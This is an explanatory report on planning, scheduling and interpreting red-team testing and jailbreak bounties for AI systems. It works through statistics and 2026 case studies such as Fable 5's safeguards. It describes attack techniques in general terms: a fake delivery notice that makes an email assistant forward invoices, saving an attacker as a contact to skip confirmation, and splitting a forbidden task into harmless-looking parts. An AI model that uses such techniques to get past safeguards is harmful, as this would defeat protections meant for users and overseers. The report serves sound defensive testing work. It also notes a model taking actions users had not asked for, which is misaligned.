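A better agreement could keep the exact prompts and dangerous answers confidential for as long as they remained useful to an attacker, while letting the developer share them privately with a government AI institute and other companies whose models might be affected. The tester could reveal that the flaw existed, which model it affected and when the developer fixed it, either after the fix or after an agreed deadline. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days before disclosing a flaw. Fixing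 a model may take longer, but a tester should know the deadline before signing.

The rules also need to cover disagreements. If a developer rejects a report because it considers the behaviour harmless, it has little reason to forbid the tester from writing about that behaviour. If it believes the material is too dangerous to publish, it should explain why and consider paying the tester, even when the report falls outside the bounty's rules. Otherwise a developer could avoid both paying for a finding and being criticised over it.

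Public credit matters to testers who want a job or an academic career. Gray Swan offered the ten contestants with the most successes fast-tracked interviews with the company and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such interviews can be worth more than a small cash prize. Testers who sign a strict confidentiality agreement may have nothing to show a future employer. Developers can easily fix this by publishing the names of successful testers who consent, with the date and general type of flaw but no technical details.

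Testers may also want to know who will use their attacks. Gray Swan told contestants in 2025 that it wouldn't train its own defences on their work, and that the attacks would go to AI developers and support the UK institute's research. Every agreement should include a statement like this, because a working attack has commercial value beyond the bounty and testers can't take it back once they've shared it.

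## Scheduling tests and using what they find

A developer with good testers and fair terms still has to decide when to test. Testers who start too early will attack a version that is replaced before launch, while starting too late leaves engineers without enough time to fix the problems found. The product will also keep changing after launch, so the findings from even a well-timed round will eventually apply to an old version.

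### Matching the format to the stage

Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every new version of a system. They are good at catching regressions, where something that used to work stops working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with older ones on difficult prompts in eight categories of forbidden content. The scores are mostly similar, but on gore GPT-5.5 stayed within the rules 80% of the time, Sol 70.8% and Luna, the cheapest model, 58.5%. Automated tests can find drops like these without a hired expert.

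OpenAI also tests new models on ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. Before launch, this method predicted that replies breaking the rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The method is less informative about attackers, because the people in those conversations were responding to the old model and couldn't adapt to the new one.

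Expert sessions are most useful on a near-final version with its safeguards on, while there is still time for repairs. If the experts need a week and a typical repair takes two weeks, the developer should start at least five weeks before launch, which leaves time for a second repair if the first fails.

A company that trains its own model has reason to bring in experts earlier as well. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of outside testing, spread over Beam's development, and used failures from earlier rounds to train the model. The testers covered 13 kinds of harm, with an average of about 115 hours per kind. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it this way, so it has less to gain from early sessions.

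A private bounty before release makes sense once the experts have stopped finding easy flaws. Otherwise the developer will pay bounties for problems its own staff could have found. Two to four weeks with a few dozen accepted applicants is probably enough to show whether people with different habits find anything new. Anthropic's occasional programmes for classifiers it hopes to launch are close to this model, whereas OpenAI announced its biology bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after releasing them.

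After launch, a standing bounty covers the long periods when the developer has no red-teaming exercise planned. Developers can also keep running automated attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 with automated attacks, and plans to keep running them while the model is in use.

### What should trigger a new round

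Some changes should be tested without waiting for the next scheduled test. The most obvious is a switch to a new model, even if it seems better overall. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it rarely did so. The developer of the email assistant that must not forward invoices would want to know this before switching models.

A new tool gives attackers another place to plant instructions or another action to trigger. It can also affect ordinary refusals. When Reflection gave Beam access to web search, the model refused or redirected slightly fewer harmful requests.

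Developers should also schedule a test when they change a safeguard, particularly if they relax it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber safeguards that block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it intends to make them interfere less with legitimate use. Each adjustment could let an old attack through. When Sol blocks a request, the user can retry it on a less capable model, so testers should do the same.

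After an incident, such as an attack on its own users or a published attack on a similar product, a developer needs a small, quick round of red-teaming on the weakness involved. Two people who spend three days looking for other ways to exploit that weakness will probably help more than a general exercise two months later.

No developer can run a full round of testing for every change. To decide how much to test, a developer can list what the change lets an attacker reach or do that was impossible before. An overnight run of the automated tests may be enough if engineers only reword an instruction to the model, but if the assistant can now make payments, experts should attack it before any customer has that feature.

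Some changes to an AI system come from a supplier and are easy to miss. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A company that builds on another developer's model should therefore run its automated tests every week or so, even if its own engineers have changed nothing.

### Testing the version that ships

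Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. They developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

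Developers sometimes test one version and apply the results to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with additional computation running in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This saves a lot of work but depends on the developer guessing correctly where the two versions will differ.

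Automated tests can check some of these guesses with little effort. Reflection released Beam in three numerical formats, two of them compressed to make the model cheaper to run. The full version refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and the compressed versions 89.7% and 88.5%. Compression therefore seems to have had little effect on refusals, but these results don't show whether all three versions resist a determined attacker equally well.

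To avoid testing a different version from the one it launches, a developer can record the exact model, standing instructions, tools, and safeguard settings used in the expert sessions. On launch day, it should compare that record with the live product and use an ordinary customer account to replay a few attacks that each safeguard blocked in testing. If an attack now succeeds, a safeguard may be off or set differently.

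### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Recital 114, which explains the purpose of the rule, calls for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and for continued assessment of risks afterwards. Article 55 doesn't set a number of hours or an interval between rounds. The code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance adds lighter evaluations at trigger points during development. A company can define these points by time, computing power or who has access.

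California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure and doesn't specifically require adversarial testing. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators' role in them, by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Neither law would specify when the developer of an ordinary email assistant should hire testers.

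### Two real calendars

OpenAI's biology bounty began as separate campaigns, the first for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The dates for GPT-5.5 come from heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, and the others come from OpenAI's announcements.

| Target | Applications | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
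| GPT-5.6 and later models | Continuous, announced 9 July 2026 | Continuous |

A time-limited campaign concentrates people's attention on one model, and the deadline gives them a reason to finish. But it can start late and give some participants less time than others. Testing of GPT-5 began nearly six weeks after the model's release. In the GPT-5.5 campaign, the first people accepted had up to 13 weeks to test, while anyone accepted on the last day for applications had five.

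The permanent programme lets OpenAI change the target without recruiting testers again. OpenAI announced the move to GPT-5.6 on the date of that model's system card, and earlier applicants didn't have to reapply. But testers with no deadline can keep putting off the work. A developer with a permanent programme should therefore check how many people are actively testing, and add a short campaign with a bonus when that number drops or an important new model comes out.

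Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contests are more frequent. After the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues planned to run new rounds every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Another began in October.

Kahn reports that the October contest adds new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan also added new targets weekly in its 2025 agent contest, which Croft describes. Weekly releases give people a reason to come back and let latecomers start on scenarios the leaders haven't already spent days attacking. The organisers can also correct a badly designed scenario before releasing the next batch. Between the big contests, Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new practice challenges every Wednesday.

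Frequent new scenarios make it harder to compare rounds. If contestants succeed half as often in August as in April, the models may be more resistant to attack, the scenarios may be harder, or the best contestants may not have taken part. An organiser who wants to measure progress could reuse a few unpublished scenarios in each round.

### Following one finding through the repair cycle

Suppose that in May, a month after the email assistant's launch, a bounty hunter reports that a fake delivery notice makes the assistant send out an invoice. The developer's staff reproduce the attack on a new account, where it works in 12 of 20 runs. They save the logs and the exact version of the assistant.

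Next, an attacker model writes 300 variants overnight, and 80 of them work at least half the time. The engineers need examples to develop a fix, but if they see all 80, nobody can use those attacks to tell whether the fix stops the technique or only the examples.

Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, to strengthen GPT-5.6. They measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and left out agentic coding entirely. GPT-5.6 eventually resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these withheld tests, and 89% in the best case. The results suggest that training on weaker attacks can help against stronger and less familiar ones, though many attacks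 still succeeded.

The email assistant's developer can do this on a small scale by giving its engineers the 40 weaker variants and withholding the 40 stronger ones. The engineers first train a filter, which blocks 38 of the variants they have seen but only 22 of the withheld ones. They then make the assistant ask the user before it sends an attachment to a new address. After this change, none of the 80 variants gets an invoice out without the user's approval. The second fix is probably more durable because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

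The developer then pays the finder to spend half a day testing the repaired version. Finders often know about approaches that nearly worked but didn't make it into the report. This finder gets the assistant to save the attacker's address as a contact. The assistant then no longer treats the address as new, and sends the invoice without asking for confirmation. The engineers have to close that route and test again. A bounty that pays only for new flaws gives the finder little reason to do this work, since a good repair would leave them with nothing to report.

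Once the repair holds, the developer adds the original attack to the regression set, a collection of old attacks to replay on every build. The developer also adds the contact-list attack, a few variants that differ most from one another, and a harmless request to send an invoice. Each entry records the date, the weakness it tests and what the assistant should do.

Even a complete repair cycle addresses only reported flaws. Penligent, a security company, notes that the AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of cyber testing before GPT-5.6's launch, although OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks the AISI reported.

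### Why a regression set goes stale

A regression set is good for checking whether an old flaw has come back, but it becomes a poor measure of how hard the product is to break. For example, Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the late-2025 contest on GPT-5.6, and the model resisted all of them. The scoring system recorded one successful attack, but a person checked it and found that the score was wrong.

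GPT-Red then wrote new attacks for a copy of the same contest, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. That is still enough for a persistent attacker, but someone who looked only at the replayed attacks might conclude that the model was safe.

The difference is unsurprising because the contestants had written their attacks for older models, while GPT-Red could revise its attacks when they failed against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate may overstate the risk to users because Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 without a real product's additional protections. It may also understate the risk because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

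Tests of forbidden content become outdated in a similar way. OpenAI introduced its current set because models' scores on the old one had started to get too close to the maximum to show much progress. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models still handled badly, and it will presumably have to do this again as the models improve.

Publishing attacks can shorten a benchmark's useful life, since developers may train on them without fixing the underlying weakness. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 successful attacks in their contest but published only 95, all of which worked on the open model Qwen and failed on every closed model. They offered to run the full set for people who asked. Withholding the rest should keep the benchmark useful for longer, although the participating companies received the attacks on their own models.

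A developer can deal with staleness by keeping two sets of tests. The first is a regression set of old attacks, and somebody has to investigate if any of them succeeds. The second contains new attacks that people and the strongest available attacker model write against the current version, perhaps every three months. After the engineers fix a weakness, the attacks that exposed it move from the second set to the first. The developer should report the two results separately, because a few successful new attacks can look negligible when they are counted with a hundred old ones that all fail.

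The developer should keep an old attack in the test set even if it has failed for a year, because a new model may bring the weakness back and replaying the attack takes little effort. The developer should remove a test only when it no longer applies, for example because the assistant has lost the tool that the attack used.

### A year with 600 expert hours

Suppose the email assistant's developer can afford 600 hours of expert testing in a year. It plans to launch the assistant in April, give it access to users' calendars in June and replace its underlying model in September. Automated tests run on every build, and the bounty rewards come from a separate budget.

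| When | What the experts do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January | Write the threat model and attack an early version | 60 |
| Late February | Attack the near-final version with its safeguards on | 180 |
| March | Retest repairs while a private bounty runs | 40 |
| April | Check the live product as the standing bounty opens | 20 |
| June | Attack the new calendar features before release | 80 |
| September | Attack the new model before the switch | 120 |
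| Any time | Investigate incidents and difficult bounty reports | 100 |

The plan uses 280 hours before launch and keeps 320 for later. Some managers will want to spend all 600 before launch, when the product is getting the most attention. A rough calculation shows what they would lose. Assume that every 100 hours of testing finds half of the serious flaws still left in a version. If it starts with N flaws, the expected number found after h hours is

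F = N × (1 − 0.5^(h/100))

Assume also that the launch version has 12 serious flaws, the calendar features add five and the new model adds eight.

| Source of flaws | Flaws | Found under the plan | Found if all hours go before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 12 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Calendar features | 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| New model | 8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 16.9 | 11.8 |

Testers would find only about 1.5 more flaws in the launch version if the developer moved the other 320 hours before launch. Under the plan, they use 200 of those hours to find between six and seven flaws in the later changes, leaving 120 hours for the launch check and unexpected problems. If the developer had used all its expert hours by April, it also could not have investigated the fake delivery notice in May or paid the finder to test the repair.

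The numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because automated tests and the standing bounty would find some of the later flaws even without the experts. But bounty hunters can usually attack a change only after customers have it, while the planned sessions in June and September happen before release.

Spending more before launch would be right if a remaining flaw could cause severe harm that the developer couldn't undo, though delaying the launch might be better. Spending more would also be right for a model like Beam, whose weights anyone can download, because Reflection can publish a corrected version but can't make people stop using the old one.

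The 100 hours in reserve are easy to lose if another team takes the budget or no suitable expert is free when something goes wrong. The developer should arrange in advance for two or three testers to start within a few days of a call. If most of the reserve is left in November, the testers can use it to write new attacks for the next year's tests.

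## Working out what the results show

Test results are hardest to interpret when testers have found very little, because the system may be strong or the testers may have lacked skill or time. Simple arithmetic can show how much risk could remain when testers find nothing.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

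P(none) = e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when λT is almost exactly 3, which for 1,000 hours means a rate of three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, a blank result would happen less than one time in 20. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about three per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after a blank result, the upper limit is 3 divided by the amount of testing.

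Now suppose people with the same skills and access spend 10,000 hours attacking the released model. That is a small total for a popular product, since 1,000 people would reach it by spending ten hours each. At the upper limit, they would make about 30 discoveries.

| Hours of testing with no find | Upper limit per 1,000 hours | Discoveries this allows in 10,000 hours of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 300 |
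| 1,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

Thirty is the highest number consistent with the result, and the real number may be much lower. But even at a rate ten times lower, 0.3 discoveries per 1,000 hours, the testers had a 74% chance of finding nothing, while the later attackers have a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. One may be enough, because other people can copy it.

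The limit rises to 4.7 per 1,000 hours if testers make one discovery in 1,000 hours, and to 6.3 if they make two. The same method works when testers count attempts instead of hours, as when they retest repaired flaws.

All of this assumes that later attackers will resemble the testers, but some may be more skilled, and others may have better attacker models than existed during the test. How the testing hours are divided also matters. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous work, 200 people who spend five hours each won't find it, even though they record 1,000 hours in total. The results can also overstate the risk, since real attackers may see less of the system than testers did or lose their accounts before they get far.

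### Estimating how many flaws are left

When testers do find flaws, a developer can use a method from ecology to estimate how many they missed. To count fish, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many have marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the email assistant, and another team, working separately, finds 15. Six flaws appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 are 30% of the total, so there are about 50:

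N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, which leaves about 21 that nobody has found.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. With four flaws in common instead of six, the estimate would be 75, and with eight it would be about 38. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 50 to 47, with a 95% range from the 29 already known to about 67. This range is too wide for a precise forecast, but a manager can conclude from it that the list of 29 is probably incomplete.

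Similar testers make the estimate too low. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, 30 of them easy to find and 70 hard, and each team finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. Each team then finds 22, and on average they have about eight in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives an estimate of about 59 flaws instead of 100. Two teams that know the same tricks will find many of the same flaws, and this overlap lowers the estimate even when many flaws remain. Flaws that neither team could find, such as those that only appear in a language nobody on either team speaks, don't affect the estimate.

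The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks only email and the other only calendars, their findings will overlap little, which inflates the estimate. Counting two versions of the same attack as separate flaws has the same effect. A developer using the method should give both teams the same scope and the same version of the system, stop them from sharing findings until both have finished, and decide beforehand what makes two flaws the same. Splitting six testers with 180 hours between them into two groups of three adds little work beyond the time spent finding the same flaws twice.

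### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it has extra classifiers. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing".

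The hours appear to have come from a public bounty described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. In it, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took roughly 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per attempt. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

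By the rule of three, this result is consistent with up to three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours of similar effort. Anthropic also cautioned that participants couldn't connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

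Experts also made faster progress than the crowd. The UK's AISI developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably make it finish a long one. The AISI was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that these times didn't measure how Fable 5 compared with other models, partly because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

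Less than 48 hours after Fable 5 launched, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). He published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The spokesperson also said that talking the model out of a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

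The last point is technically sound, and a reply from Opus 4.8 in a Fable 5 conversation could easily cause confusion. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and an outsider can't tell from screenshots alone who was right.

A different technique led the US government to impose export controls. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June and gave them a report on a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

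Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood the concern to be about a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The statement also said that all parties together had spent "thousands of hours" attacking the safeguards. This total is larger than the bounty's because it includes government, private and internal testers.

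The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In its announcement, Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write it.

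Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with the new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Amazon's finding is compatible with the claim that 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, because the technique was narrow. The bounty probably wouldn't have counted it, since it rewarded completing offensive tasks and Amazon had mostly got the model to do work that defenders do every day. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence for judging how much the bypass mattered, though the company had an obvious interest in the answer. Everyone involved could have saved time by agreeing before the launch on how serious a bypass must be to justify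 withdrawing a model. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks grew out of this dispute.

### When two counts disagree

On 16 June, Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN had replayed its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 before the shutdown. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall blames Pliny's claim for the export controls, but Anthropic's and Axios's accounts contradict this explanation.

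0DIN runs a bounty business and sells a scanner for this kind of test, so it benefits when customers think that models are easy to break. Its count of eleven working jailbreaks could still be right even if none of them is universal, because a jailbreak can work on a few requests, or outside cybersecurity, without unlocking everything the classifiers block. Another tester, whom Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks with harmful requests about hacking, and Fable 5 complied with none.

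Some of the fall from 130 to 11 is probably a real improvement, but Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how much of it 0DIN had run when access ended, so readers can't convert the counts to rates. Replaying old jailbreaks is also a static test. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the web version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports that fixed ways of disguising a request now hardly ever work on these two models, and that most of the remaining failures come from attacks that adapt to the target.

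A later disagreement was about what counts as a break. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes 74 hours of attacks by a contractor, Trajectory Labs, whose testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was work its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into parts that looked harmless and never gave Fable 5.1 the whole task. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and the other four did so only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

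From the same transcripts, the contractor counted 11 and Anthropic counted close to zero. Anthropic expects weaker models to manage comparable results without help from Fable 5.1. That would settle the matter if true, and running the weaker models alone on the same four tasks would be a simple way to check. Real attackers can use as many models as they like, so an exercise that only counts what one model does alone may understate the risk.

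The wording of the main claim also changed between the two documents. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In September, it said that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, such as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to find and stayed secret might not count as critical. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak either, but 74 hours without finding one is still consistent with a rate of up to one every 25 hours.

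### Comparing effort across programmes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a bounty Anthropic ran on a prototype that screened a model's inputs and outputs. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

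Anthropic revised its Constitutional Classifiers system and opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, the company published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which gives results for a successor that needs less compute. Red-teamers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

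| Programme | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper limit per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, bounty reported in early 2025 | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Revised version, public demonstration, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, reported in January 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Safeguards similar to Fable 5's, public bounty, June 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

The first two rows show why a result of zero discoveries needs an upper limit on the discovery rate. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours was still consistent with a rate as high as three or four discoveries in the next 3,700, so the one discovery made in that time would have been unsurprising even if Anthropic hadn't changed the system in between.

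The 2026 classifiers may well be stronger than the version in the demonstration, but that conclusion needs evidence beyond the zeros. If attackers still found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours would produce none 63% of the time. The later programmes also used different tasks and participants, and all four totals of hours are estimates.

The AISI usually reports how long its experts take to break a system, which gives a result even when every system fails. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours between models released over six months. The AISI summarised the improvement as roughly 40-fold, according to UK Tech News' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The institute had still found a way past every system it tested.

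How long it takes to get harmful help from a model depends heavily on the subject. According to Davies, it took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single time for a whole model can hide its weakest area. He also found that more capable models were not much more resistant, with capability scores accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. He credits the improvement in resistance to companies' work on safeguards.

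The time an expert takes to break a model is easy to overinterpret. If discoveries come at random, a single seven-hour search gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average that runs from about two hours to more than 270. Timing several experts working separately would narrow this range. Testers also improve and reuse their tools, so a model that takes as long to break as last year's may be harder to break. The six hours that the AISI spent on GPT-5.5 in 2026 therefore don't show that progress has stopped since the seven-hour result.

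Compared with the bounty figures, these times show that how much testers find per hour depends heavily on who they are. The AISI found a jailbreak for single questions on Fable 5's safeguards in a few hours, while the bounty crowd had two successes on individual tasks in about 1,000 hours. The two groups had different goals and tools, so nobody can calculate how many crowd hours equal one expert hour. But a developer that expects expert attackers should apply the rule of three only to its expert hours.

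### Is red-teaming a show of safety?

A more basic criticism is Feffer and Sinha's charge of "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, their targets, who took part and what happened to the results, so a company can truthfully use the name for very weak testing.

Large totals can also reassure people more than they should. "Over 1,000 hours", for example, is about six months of full-time work for one person. A bounty that nobody wins is also good publicity, regardless of why nobody won it.

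Defenders reply that red-teaming finds real flaws and that developers fix many of them. Feffer and Sinha accept that red-teaming can be useful and that companies may do effective work in private. Developers also publish some unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 quotes the AISI's account of a jailbreak that took a few hours, which a company interested only in appearances would have left out.

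The criticism is stronger against the claims people make about red-teaming than against the work itself. One way to tell the difference is to ask what result would have delayed the launch. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a much better standard than a promise to test thoroughly, because testing can show that it wasn't met. Whether Fable 5 met it is debatable. The AISI broke the safeguards for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it had still not reliably completed long tasks, and Anthropic went ahead with the launch at that point.

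Anthropic defends that decision by saying it can't prevent every jailbreak and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before they are widely used. The argument is reasonable, but counting jailbreaks doesn't test it. The company would also need to let testers attack the live product without warning the staff who monitor it, and measure how long the staff take to notice and stop them.

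### What to disclose

Readers can judge an exercise only if they know how it worked. The table lists what a developer should publish and how Anthropic's launch documents for Fable 5 compare.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| The version and safeguards that people attacked | Results may not apply to another version | Most bounty attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
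| What counted as success | A strict definition produces fewer finds | Definitions of task-specific and universal jailbreaks |
| How many people tested, and their skills | A crowd of beginners may miss what one expert finds | Most of the outside organisations, but no headcount in its account of the bounty |
| Hours and attempts, including failures | Without them, nobody can calculate a rate or an upper limit | An estimate of hours for the public bounty, but only submissions for the private one |
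| Tools and access | Restrictions can make a system look stronger | No direct connection to the model and no returning to earlier points |
| Each distinct flaw, its severity and who judged it | Ten successes may share one cause | A short description of the two successful jailbreaks |
| Repairs and retests | A fix may not work | A statement that the AISI was still testing at release |
| Effects on harmless requests | A system can resist attack by refusing too much | The classifiers step in during fewer than 5% of sessions |

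This is better than most public accounts of red-teaming, and detailed enough for outsiders to notice that most of the 1,000 hours were spent on a different model. The launch post, which far more people probably read, leaves that out. A developer should put the most important limitation next to the headline figure.

A government institute or another trusted reviewer can check the prompts and answers that have to stay private, then publicly confirm the counts. Outsiders can also review the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the system card was and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Reviewers can identify missing information this way without access to the model, but they can't establish whether the published numbers are right.

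A smaller company can cover most of the list in a paragraph. For the email assistant, it might read:

> In late February, six security professionals spent 180 recorded hours attacking the near-final version of the assistant with all its safeguards on. They controlled one incoming email and could see the assistant's logs. In 2,400 attempts, they made it send an invoice to an outside address 96 times, through nine flaws. Our engineers fixed seven of the flaws, and the same testers could not reproduce those seven in 40 more hours. The other two each worked in fewer than 1% of attempts and remain open. Nobody got the assistant to send out a whole mailbox.

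A customer who reads this can calculate that 96 successes in 2,400 attempts is 4%, and can ask about the two open flaws. The customer can also apply the rule of three to the last sentence. Although 180 hours of attempts turned up no way to steal a whole mailbox, skilled attackers might still find one as often as once every 60 hours.
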